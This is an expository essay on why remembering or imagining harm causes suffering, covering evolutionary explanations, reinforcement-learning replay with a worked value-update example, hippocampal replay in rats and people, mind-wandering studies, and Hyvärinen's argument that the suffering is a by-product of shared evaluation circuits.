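# Why remembered and imagined harms hurt: evolutionary explanations and their limits

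## What replay is and what switching off its suffering would mean

People spend much of their waking lives thinking about events that are not happening, such as a quarrel last week, an interview tomorrow or an accident that may never come. This often hurts. Remembering an embarrassing remark brings back the embarrassment, and thinking about an operation brings on fear, although the person is in no danger. The brains of other animals also reactivate past events and represent possible future ones, and some of those animals may feel something when this happens. Why natural selection left this suffering in place is an open question. One explanation is that the feeling itself is useful. Another is that it accompanies a useful process but contributes nothing. A third is that a brain that could rehearse harm without the hurt would have had disadvantages that outweighed its benefits, or was too unlikely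 to evolve.

A woman with a dentist's appointment on Tuesday is lying on her sofa on Sunday evening. She pictures the drill, vaguely feels the pain in her mouth, and is afraid, though nothing on the sofa can harm her. The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen discusses much the same case in *Thoughts wandering by default*, a book chapter on the wandering mind. A comparable case in animals is a rat that has escaped a predator and is back in its nest. Calvin, Erickson and colleagues (2025) set up a similar situation in *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach*, whose abstract opens with worry as a hallmark of anxiety. They had a predator-like robot guard food that rats wanted, and recorded from the hippocampus, a brain structure specialised in storing places and episodes. While the rats hesitated in the nest, the researchers could decode the robot's location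 from the activity of hippocampal cells. The recordings establish which place the rat's brain represented, but not that the rat was afraid.

### Three things called replay

Broadly, replay is the reactivation of a stored or imagined sequence of events when those events are not happening. Engineers, neuroscientists and psychologists each study something narrower, and people arguing about suffering can easily confuse these subjects.

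In experience replay, a machine-learning program trains repeatedly on stored records of its past experience. A program that learns by reward and punishment keeps an estimate of the total future reward it can expect from each situation, called the state value. After each action it computes a prediction error, the difference between the expected and actual outcomes, and adjusts the estimate slightly. Learning this way takes many adjustments, and real experience comes slowly, since a robot may need a second for a single action. So the program stores each experience as a record of the situation before, the action, the situation after, and the reward or punishment, then trains on it many times as if the events were happening now. Mixing old examples with new ones also keeps a neural network from overwriting what it learned earlier, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting (Hayes, Krishnan and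 colleagues, 2021, *Replay in Deep Learning*). Neither use of replay requires the program to feel anything.

Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular spot, so a run through a maze sets them off in order. In hippocampal replay, the cells fire in that order again, or in reverse, during later rest or sleep, often much faster than in the original run. *Memory reactivations during sleep* (Picard-Deland, Bernardi and colleagues, 2023) reports that replay lasts around a tenth of a second and can be as much as five to ten times faster than the original, though some recordings show no speeding up. Neuroscientists have had trouble agreeing on terms. After a Royal Society meeting in 2019, Genzel, Dragoi and colleagues (2020), in *A consensus statement*, complained that researchers were using the same terms for distinct observations. They proposed "reactivation" for any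 return of an earlier activity pattern and kept "replay" for reactivation that preserves information about sequence. A year later, Hayes and colleagues said in a footnote that, for simplicity, they would use "replay" even for the return of a single pattern.

Felt replay is conscious remembering, worrying, ruminating or dreaming that feels pleasant or unpleasant, like that of the woman on the sofa. Psychologists call this pleasantness or unpleasantness valence. Suffering is consciously felt negative valence, including pain, fear and distress.

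Experience replay makes machines learn faster, and rats show something similar in the hippocampus, but it would take separate evidence to show that dread of the dentist is a learning process and that the dread helps. A burst of replay in a rat lasts a tenth of a second, which makes it a poor match for ten minutes of dread. Picard-Deland and colleagues compared sleep reactivations with dreams point by point and concluded that people are unlikely to experience the reactivations directly as dreams. Hyvärinen does treat wandering thoughts, rat replay and the engineering method as answers to one computational problem, though he grants that some scientists resist the parallel because it would seem to imply that rats think. Even if he is right, showing that hippocampal replay improves a rat's memory would not show whether feeling bad during replay improves anything.

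### How often minds wander, and how it feels

The best-known figures on everyday felt replay come from *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (Killingsworth and Gilbert, 2010). Killingsworth and Gilbert used an iPhone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100, what they were doing, and whether they were thinking about something else. Those who said yes also reported whether the other thing was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. People's minds were wandering in 46.9% of all samples, and in at least 30% of the samples taken during each activity except making love. Happiness ratings averaged 8.8 points lower when people's minds were wandering.

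Nearly all of that gap came from neutral and unpleasant thoughts. People thinking of something pleasant were about as happy as people attending to what they were doing. Happiness was 7.2 points lower during neutral thoughts and 23.9 points lower during unpleasant ones. Unpleasant topics made up 26.5% of the wandering, so they occupied roughly one waking moment in eight.

The volunteers contributed 7.9 samples each on average. They had signed up through a website, so they do not represent people in general. The evidence that mind-wandering causes unhappiness is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Killingsworth and Gilbert found that wandering in one sample predicted lower happiness in the next, typically hours later, while unhappiness did not predict later wandering. The drop was about one point on a 100-point scale. Later studies of this effect have had mixed results, and one found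 instead that low mood came before wandering.

Later work links mood more to the content of thoughts than to mind-wandering itself. In *When Is a Wandering Mind Unhappy?* (2024), Gross, Raynes and colleagues noted that the earlier study had asked how pleasant thoughts were only when minds had wandered. They prompted 337 students six times a day for a week and asked about pleasantness every time, then analysed the moments when the students were talking to themselves in their heads. Whether the mind had wandered accounted for 1.2% of the variation in mood, while how positive or negative the thought was accounted for 29.3%. The second figure probably overstates the link, because students rated thought and mood within the same two minutes and one rating may well have influenced the other, but the difference is very large. *On the relationship between unprompted thought and affective well-being*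 (2024), a meta-analysis of 64 studies and 23,168 participants, found an overall correlation of −0.18 between unprompted thought and well-being. The size and even the direction of the correlation varied with the content of the thoughts and the method of the study.

Reported frequencies also vary. Minds wandered at 23.6% of the prompts that Gross and colleagues sent, and at 26.2% of those in a similar study, *The silver lining of a mind in the clouds*. In one condition of *Time, valence, and imagination*, unpleasant thoughts outnumbered pleasant ones by 45.5% to 28.2%, whereas Killingsworth and Gilbert had found more pleasant thoughts than unpleasant ones. In all of these studies, felt replay is common and much of it is unpleasant.

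*How Self-Generated Thought Shapes Mood* (Ruby, Smallwood and colleagues, 2013) found that thoughts about the past and other people preceded worse mood even when the thoughts were positive, whereas thoughts about one's own future preceded better mood even when they were negative. The woman's Sunday-evening fear of the dentist is a negative thought about her own future, so it may hurt while it lasts and still leave her in a slightly better mood afterwards. This is a reason to distinguish how replay feels from how it affects mood later.

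### Four effects, and a switch for one of them

When a drill slips or a predator lunges at a rat in real life, at least four things happen. The person flinches, or the rat runs for its nest. The body becomes aroused, with a faster heartbeat, tense muscles and stress hormones in the blood. The brain registers that the situation was bad and worse than expected, and revises its estimates. The person, and perhaps the rat, also feels pain or fear. Replaying the same event might produce all of these effects or only some. An off switch is a mechanism that stops or weakens one of a signal's usual effects during replay.

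People mostly don't act out the movements in what they replay. The woman does not push an imaginary drill away. *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, a review, describes an experiment in which rats received mild shocks at one end of a track. On later visits they stopped short of that end and turned round. Just before they turned, their hippocampal cells replayed the path into the shock zone. This shows that a brain can represent a run into danger without the animal making one. It need not mean that anything blocked the rats' legs, since hippocampal activity may never control them directly.

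Arousal often remains during replay. A person can lie awake with a pounding heart over something that is days away. But arousal is distinct from the feeling that accompanies it. Climbing stairs makes the heart pound without fear, and a drug that slows the heart can steady a nervous violinist's hands while she still worries about the concert.

Replay would be pointless without the evaluation. If picturing the drill did not register as bad, the woman could not learn from a past visit or plan a better one. Hyvärinen accepts that whatever computes state values has to be active, at least to some extent, during wandering thoughts. But he thinks the visceral unpleasantness is unnecessary, and suspects it is a side effect of a computational shortcut.

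The effect in question is the conscious feeling of unpleasantness. If a woman could switch off only that feeling, she would still go over the appointment, count the drilling as bad and decide to ask for an anaesthetic, but she would not suffer on the sofa. Whether this is possible depends on what feelings are. The feeling may be the evaluation itself once the brain has broadcast it, that is, made it available to most of its systems at once. In that case, no switch could remove the feeling and leave the evaluation. Or epiphenomenalism may be true, meaning that brain processes produce feelings that have no effects of their own. Selection could then never have acted on the feeling directly.

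### Adaptation, by-product and constraint

Following Ernst Mayr, biologists distinguish proximate explanations, which describe mechanisms, from ultimate explanations, which describe evolutionary history. The proximate explanation of her fear on the sofa is that picturing the drill activates certain circuits, and their activity produces fear. The ultimate explanation is that, among her ancestors, brains that worked this way left at least as many descendants as the alternatives that arose. A complete proximate explanation can leave the ultimate one open. Even if real and imagined drilling turned out to use exactly the same circuits, biologists would still have to explain why selection never separated them. They have three broad kinds of explanation for this.

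An adaptation is a trait that selection favoured because of an effect it has. For example, the dark form of the peppered moth spread in soot-blackened English woods because birds found it harder to spot than the pale form on dark bark. It became rare again after the air cleared.

A by-product exists because it comes with another trait that selection favoured, not because of any effect of its own. Blood is red because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, is red; the colour has no use inside a vein. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated the idea with an example from architecture in their 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. When a dome rests on rounded arches, tapering triangular spaces called spandrels form where the arches meet. In the basilica of San Marco in Venice, mosaics fit the spandrels so well that a visitor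 might think the builders made the arches to create the spaces. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of making the same mistake when they divided animals into traits and invented a purpose for each. A by-product can still acquire a use later, as the spandrels did when they were decorated with mosaics.

A constraint is a limit set by development, ancestry or available mutations that keeps a better design from evolving. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx leaves the brain, passes close to the larynx, runs down the neck into the chest, loops around a large artery and runs back up to the larynx. The route made sense in fish, which have no neck. A direct route would require a change in how the embryo forms its arteries, and such changes are rare and can cause other problems.

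Redness doesn't reduce fitness, so it needs no further explanation. Felt replay seems to reduce fitness, since the woman loses sleep and a rat too frightened to leave its nest goes hungry. Anyone who calls the suffering a by-product must therefore also explain why selection did not remove it. Either some constraint prevented its removal, or removing it would have reduced fitness more than keeping it did.

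The best evidence would come from individuals who replay the same events and evaluate them alike but differ in how much they feel. If the feeling is an adaptation, those who feel less should make worse choices, such as skipping check-ups or walking back to the robot, and should have left fewer offspring under the conditions in which the trait evolved. The feeling should also be strongest when it can still change what the animal does. If the feeling is a by-product, it should vary with the mechanism that produces it, whether or not it is useful at the time, and dulling it without impairing the evaluation should do no harm. If the feeling persists because of a constraint, there should be little heritable variation for selection to act on. Comparing lineages can help identify constraints. Octopuses have eyes much like ours but without the blind spot, which suggests that the vertebrate blind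 spot is an accident of ancestry rather than a requirement of good eyesight.

Clean comparisons of the first sort are difficult because nobody can measure a rat's fear apart from its behaviour and physiology, and treatments that dull a person's dread tend to change arousal and evaluation too. People therefore argue from how well an ability seems designed for its use. In *Simulation and the Evolution of Thought*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that individual memory evolved for planning, such as finding a route, and that the ability to reconstruct one's past as a story is a "retrofitted kludge". Her evidence is that people do it so badly. If she is right, what psychotherapists call negative rehearsal, the self-punishing return to an old humiliation, relies on an ability that did not originally evolve for telling stories about the past. But clumsiness is weak evidence, because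 planning may only ever have needed a rough memory. Apparent usefulness is no stronger as evidence, since dread of the drill could make people brush their teeth or keep them away from the dentist until a tooth can't be saved.

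## How replay works, why it returns to bad events, and whether it is conscious

A learner that changes only slightly after each experience needs many repetitions of an event to learn from it, but repeating some events, such as meeting a predator, is dangerous. Experience replay, which the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin described in a 1992 paper, supplies the repetitions from memory.

### Three places and one bad outcome

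An animal walks through three places, A, B and C, in that order, and something bad happens just after C. Count the bad outcome as −10 and start all three state values at 0. Whenever the animal leaves a place, it works out a target, which is the outcome it has just had plus its estimate for the next place. It multiplies the next place's estimate by 0.9, the discount, because later outcomes count for less than immediate ones. Then it moves its old estimate halfway to the target, so the learning rate is 0.5. With V for state value:

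new V(place) = old V(place) + 0.5 × (outcome + 0.9 × V(next place) − old V(place))

The part in brackets is the prediction error. On the first walk, A stays at 0 because nothing happens after it and B still has a value of 0. B stays at 0 for the same reason. The −10 comes after C, so C drops to −5. Only C now has a negative value, so if the animal were at A tomorrow, it would set off along the same path.

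Suppose it rests and replays the walk backwards. C drops first, from −5 to −7.5. Nothing bad happened on leaving B, but B led to C, so the target for B is 0.9 × −7.5, or −6.75, and B moves halfway there, to −3.375. The target for A is then 0.9 × −3.375, or about −3.04, and A moves halfway there, to about −1.52. A single backward replay has now lowered the value of A, at the start of the path. A forward replay would leave A at 0, because it updates A while B is still at 0.

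| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the real walk | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| After one forward replay | 0 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
| After one backward replay | −1.52 | −3.375 | −7.5 |
| After three backward replays | −4.81 | −7.03 | −9.38 |
| Where the values settle | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |

The forward replay changes the estimates exactly as a second real walk would, except that the animal doesn't get hurt again. In this respect, replay is more useful for harms than for rewards. An animal can return to food and learn something on every visit, but it should stay away from a predator, so it must learn as much as it can from one memory of the encounter.

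With a learning rate of 1, one backward replay would bring all three places to their final values. But such large steps work badly when outcomes vary. If the bad thing happens on only one visit in ten, the right value for C is −1, but a learner that took full steps would jump to −10 after the bad visit and back to 0 after the next harmless one. Small steps average over many visits, but replaying only the bad visit can distort that average. Four replays of it take C from −5 to about −9.7, nearly ten times the right value. To avoid this, the learner has to replay the harmless visits too, roughly as often as they occur. A person who repeatedly goes over one humiliating party, and never the uneventful ones, is learning from a biased sample.

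Replay also takes time that the learner could spend gathering new experience. In the chapter *Thoughts wandering by default*, Hyvärinen says a sensible design would therefore replay when nothing else needs doing. He thinks this is why thoughts wander when people are bored or resting. It would explain why the woman with the dentist's appointment thinks about the drill while sitting on her sofa on Sunday evening, and not while crossing a busy road.

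### Choosing what to replay

Lin's programs replayed stored records. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had already described a broader scheme, called Dyna, in 1990. A Dyna program keeps a model of where each action leads and applies the same update to outcomes drawn from the model as to real ones. It can therefore learn from harms it has never experienced, if its model can produce them. In computational terms, regret and dread could then be the same process applied to remembered and imagined events. Hyvärinen describes an intermediate case, in which a person recalls a real event but simulates having acted differently.

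Antonov and Dayan (2025) explain in *Exploring replay* that Dyna is attractive in practice because the learner does its slow planning while resting or asleep, so the planning doesn't delay its behaviour. The learner keeps the resulting preferences and can act on them without recalling anything. A rat that has learned this way can turn back from C without remembering, at that moment, what happened there.

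Neither scheme determines which event to replay next, and the choice matters, since updating A before B achieved nothing. In 1993, Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson proposed prioritised sweeping. When something surprising changes the value of a place, the program gives priority to the places that lead there. In the example, the drop at C puts B first in line, and the drop at B then does the same for A, so replay runs backwards without anyone having programmed that order. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* stresses that good and bad surprises count equally here, because both show that an estimate needs correcting. Hyvärinen illustrates backward replay with a cleaning robot that finds plenty of energy in room 42. By replaying its route backwards, the robot assigns gradually lower values to the rooms further back along the route.

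Surprise alone is a crude guide, since some surprises make no difference to what the learner should do. In 2018 the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule that takes this into account. They asked how much extra reward a learner could expect, from where it is now, if it made one particular update, and showed that the answer is a product:

worth of a replay = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the learner can expect on each visit to a place because the update changes what it does there. Need is the number of times it expects to visit that place, with later visits counting for less.

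A fork in the path at A shows how the rule treats harms. One branch leads through B and C to the bad outcome, and the other is a safe detour that takes 1 unit of effort. After its first walk, the animal rates the branch through B at 0, so it would take that branch again. The backward replay lowers that rating to −1.52, which makes the detour, rated −1, look better. By the new estimates, the gain from switching is 0.52 on each visit to A. If the animal is about to pass A once and never again, the need is 1 and the update at A is worth 0.52. If that one visit is ten steps away, the need is about 0.35 and the update is worth 0.18.

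Under the same rule, many replays of terrible events have no value. If the animal will never return to A or anywhere it treats as similar, the need is zero. If the detour carries a penalty of 9, the gain is zero, because the value of the branch through B settles at −8.1 and the branch remains the better choice however often the animal replays it. The gain also disappears once the animal has learned to take the detour every time. More replays would lower the branch's value to −3.29 and then to −4.81, but these corrections would not change what the animal does.

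The woman can still do something about Tuesday, such as asking for an anaesthetic or finding a gentler dentist, so her first few rehearsals may have some gain. Once she has made the arrangements and will go regardless of what she imagines, further rehearsals have none. The rule also favours moments when a choice can change. In Mattar and Daw's simulated mazes, replay concentrated on the last turn before the reward even more than on the places next to the reward. By analogy, her thoughts should return to the telephone call more than to the drill.

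Neither prioritised sweeping nor gain times need has a built-in preference for bad events, but a good learner may still return to them because of how it chooses where to go. An animal learns mostly about the branches it takes, and it takes those it already rates highest. If such a branch turns out better than expected, replaying that outcome gains the animal little or nothing at the fork, because it would take the branch anyway, whereas replaying a much worse outcome may change its choice. The outcomes worth replaying at the fork are therefore mostly bad. Good outcomes matter more at places further back, where they can draw the animal onto a path it would otherwise have ignored, so an unexpected reward can also set off long replays.

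The rule has weaknesses as an account of real brains. Mattar and Daw admit that a learner would have to know the result of an update before deciding whether to make it, and they do not say how a brain might avoid this problem. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* makes the same objection and adds a technical one. Many updates have no gain by themselves. For example, the animal has no choice to make along the corridor through B and C, so updating those places changes nothing until the warning reaches the fork. To keep such products from all being zero, Mattar and Daw's program gives each update a small minimum gain. The program adds up the gains along a path, so this minimum favours longer paths merely because they are longer. Some of the orderly forward sequences in the simulations may therefore result from this programming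 choice rather than the rule itself.

Antonov and Dayan instead object to the assumption that the learner already knows its surroundings. In their simplest example, a program chooses between two gambling machines. One pays out with a known probability of 0.51. The program estimates 0.50 for the other, but with great uncertainty. If it ignored that uncertainty, it would calculate a greater benefit from replaying the known machine. When it takes the uncertainty into account, it calculates a greater benefit from replaying the unknown one, which might turn out to be much better and could then pay out for a long time. Uncertainty can therefore make it worthwhile to think about options that look slightly worse.

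Antonov and Dayan's examples concern rewards, but the idea is relevant to fear. A rat that avoids a predator's den never finds out whether the predator has left, so its estimate of the danger stays uncertain and may be worth going over again. They also note that forgetting can make a settled estimate uncertain again. This could explain some repeated worry about old dangers. It wouldn't explain endless worry, because their program compares the expected benefit of each further update with the computation it requires. In one of their worked examples, the program stopped after five updates.

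### What rats replay

In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again when the rats slept. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson reported replay in reverse order in awake rats. The calculation with A, B and C suggests a use for the reverse order. It also suggests that reverse replay should follow an outcome, when the rat can use what it has just learned to update the value of earlier places on the path, and that forward replay should come before a run, when the rat has a choice to make. Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki counted both kinds on a straight track in 2007. They found that 841 of 887 forward sequences occurred at the start of the track before the rat ran, and 395 of 464 reverse sequences occurred at the other end after it had run.

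Later recordings help to distinguish gain from surprise. In 2016 Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster changed the reward at one end of a track while recording from five rats. Reverse replay there increased when they made the reward four times larger and decreased when they removed it, while forward replay hardly changed. Prioritised sweeping would predict more replay after the removal, because an empty feeder is a large, unpleasant surprise. Multiplying gain by need correctly predicts less, because the track had nowhere better for the rat to go. The decrease after this bad event is hard to reconcile with the simple idea, which Hyvärinen repeats, that brains replay whatever was strongly good or bad.

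Unlike an empty feeder, a shock is something a rat can avoid by staying away. In *Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval*, Wu, Haggerty and colleagues (2017) found that rats replay the path into a shock zone just before they turn back from it. Mattar and Daw presented Wu's data alongside their own simulation, in which a program began replaying the end of a track only after receiving a shock there. In Wu's recordings from four rats, 26 cells with firing fields in the shock zone took part in bursts of hippocampal activity after the shocks much more often than 30 cells with fields in a lit zone did before the shocks.

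The rule passes this test, but the test is fairly easy, because almost any theory that links replay to strong events would predict more replay of a place where the rat got a shock. A harder test would compare rats that can avoid the shock with rats that can't. Both groups would have equally bad memories, but under Mattar and Daw's rule, only the rats that can avoid the shock would have much reason to replay them.

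The recordings also don't show whether the replay made the rats turn back. Replay does matter in other tasks. Many replays coincide with sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus, and when experimenters interrupted these ripples in awake rats, the rats became worse at learning and performing a spatial memory task. The rats in that task were finding their way to food, so the result supports a role for replay in learning but doesn't show that replaying a danger keeps a rat safe. In the robot experiment by Calvin and colleagues, too, recordings alone can't show whether the recorded activity caused the rats' hesitation or only accompanied it.

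Rats also replay paths they have never taken. *Replay and compositional computation* (Kurth-Nelson, Behrens and colleagues, 2022) reviews several examples. In one, rats ran up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turned left or right at the top, so they never crossed the bar of the T from end to end. At rest, their hippocampal cells replayed the whole crossing. In another, experimenters put food in a part of a maze that the rats could see but not enter, and the rats replayed paths into it. Joining pieces in a similar way would let a brain construct a route to a danger it has never met, as a person does when dreading an accident. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also suggest, in what they call a speculative hypothesis, that the brain may use replay to combine ideas of any kind and draw conclusions from them.

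### What people replay

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a healthy person's hippocampus, so most human studies look for replay from outside the head. Many use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the faint magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Volunteers first see a set of pictures many times in random order, while researchers train a computer program to recognize the pattern of brain activity that each picture evokes. The volunteers then learn how the pictures are connected, such as that the chair always comes before the ball. Finally, the researchers check whether the same patterns return quickly and in the learned order while the volunteers rest. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind, in which volunteers learned routes through six linked pictures. At rest, their brains replayed the pictures in reverse, about 20 times faster than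 they had seen them, with an entire sequence lasting about 120 milliseconds.

Such replay seems to help with planning. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, Eldar and colleagues had 40 volunteers play a game in which they earned money by moving to more valuable pictures. Those who replayed their steps during the task were able to adjust what they did. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more beneficial. After they had seen the result and no choice was pending, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which the researchers interpret as a way of preserving memories that might otherwise fade. If so, some replay has little to do with working out what is good or bad, and a theory of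 gain and need explains only part of what replay does.

Fewer of these experiments have involved harm. Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, studied how people avoid harm when they must rely on a mental model of a task instead of trial and error. They linked this ability to the reactivation of parts of the task in the brain. Unlike the rats on Wu's track, which had felt the shock, people often have to rely on a mental model to avoid things that have never happened to them.

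Jessica McFadyen, Yunzhe Liu and Raymond Dolan combined reward and punishment in one experiment in 2023. McFadyen told Medical Xpress (2023) that rodents replay both paths towards rewards and paths they should avoid, and that she wanted to know what happens when an animal or person can't tell which kind lies ahead. Volunteers had to decide whether to approach or avoid an uncertain situation that might lead to reward or punishment. The balance between replay of rewarding paths and replay of punishing ones predicted their choice. This goes further than the findings in shocked rats, because replay varied with the decision as well as with the memory of something bad. But someone already inclined to stay away may replay different paths for that reason, so this result doesn't establish that replay shaped the choice.

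All the MEG results depend on detecting weak signals and short sequences amid the brain's other activity. McFadyen told Medical Xpress that reliable measures are hard to get even with machine learning. She also left for later work the questions of how replay relates to the negative simulations of past and future that are so important in depression and anxiety, and how far people can control those simulations. Experiments on choices between paths in a laboratory game had not answered these questions.

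### Whether anyone feels it

Hippocampal replay may be what people feel when they worry, it may supply material to a slower process that they feel, or it may go on unnoticed beside that process. The theories of gain and need explain felt suffering only if replay is closely connected to what people feel.

A burst of replay is far shorter than a spell of dread, but that alone doesn't rule out a close connection between them. People can notice a picture shown for only a tenth of a second. Remembering a walk takes much less time than the walk did, so conscious memories are compressed too, though usually less than 20-fold. A long spell of worry might consist of many quick retrievals, each followed by several seconds of thinking about what came up.

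The picture experiments don't help much in deciding whether replay is conscious, because the researchers identify replay from patterns in the recordings, not from what the volunteers say they are thinking. In the experiment with six pictures, the volunteers did describe how they remembered the links, using phrases like "the cat sits on the chair". These descriptions show how they learned the task, but not whether they noticed anything when their brains replayed the cat and the chair in a fraction of a second during the rest period.

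Hyvärinen notes that people with damage to the hippocampus have difficulty imagining new experiences. By some definitions, the hippocampus is also part of the default-mode network, a set of brain regions that becomes more active when a person has nothing particular to do. Researchers widely assume that this network supports wandering thoughts. The hippocampus therefore seems to contribute something that conscious imagination needs, but that doesn't mean imagination becomes conscious there. Damage to the eyes impairs seeing, for example, but that doesn't mean seeing becomes conscious in the eyes. The hippocampus might only retrieve the pieces of memory that imagination combines.

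Human studies have also linked hippocampal ripples and replay to recall and to spontaneous thought. We would expect this link if replay were the basis of felt remembering, but it fits several other accounts equally well. If ripples become more frequent in the seconds before people report a memory, the ripples may retrieve the memory, which becomes conscious only when other parts of the brain process it. An unconscious search may instead trigger the ripples. Or a quiet, inattentive state may make both ripples and memories more likely, without either causing the other. Rats too have most of their ripples when they pause or rest, which supports this last possibility.

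Counting ripples also doesn't show what the hippocampus is replaying. A person might be thinking about her dentist while her hippocampus replays the route to the supermarket. To check whether the two match, researchers would have to decode the replayed sequence and compare it with what she reports thinking at that moment. They would then have to interrupt the ripples and see whether the thought stopped, or continued but became less unpleasant. The change in unpleasantness is the important result for understanding suffering. Memories of a good holiday and of a car crash may both depend on ripples, and if so, ripples alone can't explain why only the crash memory hurts.

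People's reports of their thoughts also don't match what theory predicts for useful replay. Gain falls as a learner masters its task, and rats' hippocampal cells are more active in these bursts when a place is new to them than when it is familiar. But people may go over the same humiliation for years, long after they have drawn any lesson from it, and they dread operations they have firmly decided to have. Mattar and Daw suggest that rumination could come from a fault in choosing what to replay, but they didn't test this. Persistent uncertainty might account for some cases. Or felt rumination may mostly be a different activity, which draws on the hippocampus for its scenes but doesn't follow the rules of replay in a resting rat. Hyvärinen himself accepts that some wandering thoughts, such as a superhero fantasy that could never come true, aren't plausibly replay or planning.

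If hippocampal replay is unconscious, its usefulness doesn't explain why conscious dread exists, because brains would already be learning from past harms without anyone feeling them again. If replay is conscious, its usefulness explains why a bad event keeps coming back and why the event must still count as bad when it does. An animal that replayed its walk with the −10 changed to 0 would raise its value for C from −5 to −2.5 and begin to forget that the place was dangerous.

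But an outcome can count as bad without hurting. In a program that runs the same calculation, −10 is only a number, and it doesn't have to be negative. In a task that never ends, an engineer could add 10 to the score of every outcome, making the worst one 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, every state value would rise by 100 and the learner would make the same choices as before. Learning from replay requires the brain to rank outcomes, both when they happen and when they are only remembered or imagined. Why low-ranked outcomes hurt depends on how brains do the ranking, or on something else the pain achieves.

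## The argument that felt suffering is a by-product of shared circuits

Hyvärinen (2024), in *Painful intelligence*, suggests that bad outcomes hurt during replay because of a shortcut. The brain evaluates replayed events with the circuits it uses for real ones, and these circuits set off an alarm that people feel as suffering. His argument, from the chapter *Thoughts wandering by default*, has five steps:

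1. A brain can't learn what to seek or avoid from a replayed event unless it evaluates the event as good or bad.
2. The simplest way to evaluate a replayed event is to send it through the networks that evaluate real events.
3. The brain broadcasts its error signals, which register that something has gone wrong, through the system that evolved for physical pain.
4. A brain built this way therefore can't evaluate a replayed event as bad without setting off the general alarm.
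5. Natural selection favours designs that leave more descendants, whether or not they cause suffering.

Hyvärinen offers this as a suggestion, with a "perhaps" before the conclusion. He claims only that human brains seem to work this way, not that every possible brain must. The argument concerns only replay. He regards frustration over real failures as useful, because learning depends on error signals. In his view, a humiliation at a party hurts because the brain needs that signal, and the memory of it hurts too because the brain has no separate, painless way to deliver the signal.

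### What replay has to share with real experience

To learn to avoid a danger, the brain must count the replayed danger as bad. But some replay may have other uses. Hyvärinen mentions a nice melody that keeps returning to the mind, and thinks the repetition may help the brain learn the tune, which requires no reward or punishment. Similarly, a woman might replay a car crash in her mind and strengthen her memory of which road she was on. She would learn this just as well if the crash counted as neutral, so the need to evaluate events doesn't explain why this kind of remembering hurts.

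A better reason than simplicity for replay to use the same value network as real experience is that replay is supposed to change the estimates that guide later behaviour. If the brain sent replayed events to a separate copy of the network, the copy would learn that C is dangerous, but the animal would still walk to C because the original network would still rate it as harmless. The brain would then need a way to transfer what the copy had learned to the original.

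This reasoning applies to the network that holds the estimates, but not to everything its output can trigger. The woman thinking about the dentist doesn't push away an imaginary drill, although her brain evaluates the drilling as bad. An alarm, like a movement, is a response to an evaluation the brain has already made. Learning requires the evaluation, but showing that it also requires the alarm would take a further argument.

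In 2004 Stuart Derbyshire and colleagues scanned the brains of volunteers who respond strongly to hypnosis. The volunteers felt painful heat from a probe, felt pain because of a hypnotic suggestion, or imagined the pain. The suggested pain activated many of the regions that respond to real pain, including the thalamus, insula and anterior cingulate cortex. Imagined pain produced much less activity. The brain can therefore produce pain without an injury through much of the usual network, but imagining pain doesn't normally activate that network nearly as strongly.

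Later studies also found partial overlap. In 2012 Merle Fairhurst and colleagues asked volunteers to recall painful heat they had just felt. Recall activated many of the same regions as the heat, but not the posterior insula on the side of the brain opposite the stimulated skin, and the recalled pain was less intense. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to recognise the pattern of activity that painful heat produces across the brain. The program distinguished painful heat from both the anticipation and the recall of pain with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 94%, so it rarely missed painful heat or classified anticipated or recalled pain as painful heat.

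These results rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which the brain processes a replayed injury exactly like a real one. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the two share some circuits but replay activates them less. Overlap in a scan is limited evidence even for this version, because each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, so two separate groups of cells can look like one. The pain in these experiments also came from heat on the skin, whereas the woman on the sofa feels the drill only vaguely and suffers mostly from fear. The fear circuits for real and imagined danger might overlap more than the pain circuits for real and imagined burns.

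### How an alarm reaches the whole brain

The idea that emotions work as alarms goes back to Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who proposed it in 1967. He considered a system that has many needs but can pursue only one goal at a time. An animal that is eating can't stop after every bite to consider everything else it might need to do. It needs a monitoring process that takes little effort, runs in the background, and interrupts the eating when something urgent happens. Simon identified emotion with this kind of interruption. He wrote that it could be caused by sudden events in the surroundings and bodily needs such as hunger, but also by associations in memory, with anxiety as his example.

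Hyvärinen also treats emotions as interrupts, but he thinks they typically respond to present threats, whereas wandering thoughts help the brain learn when no threat is present. If he is right, the alarm serves no purpose during replay. On Simon's account, however, a thought can be a good reason for an interruption. For example, someone who remembers while reading a novel that she left the stove on should stop reading. But this example justifies only one interruption. It doesn't justify repeated interruptions all evening about an appointment she has already arranged.

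An interrupt has to reach every part of the system that might need to stop. In the chapter *Defining suffering*, Hyvärinen argues that pain is an evolutionarily old error signal that does this. Pain reaches most of the brain's many specialized modules, makes the animal stop what it is doing and directs its attention to the injury. Several modules may also need the signal in order to learn. When more complicated error signals such as frustration evolved, they could use the existing pathway. Hyvärinen's argument depends on both this shortcut and a separate one, the use of the same networks for replay.

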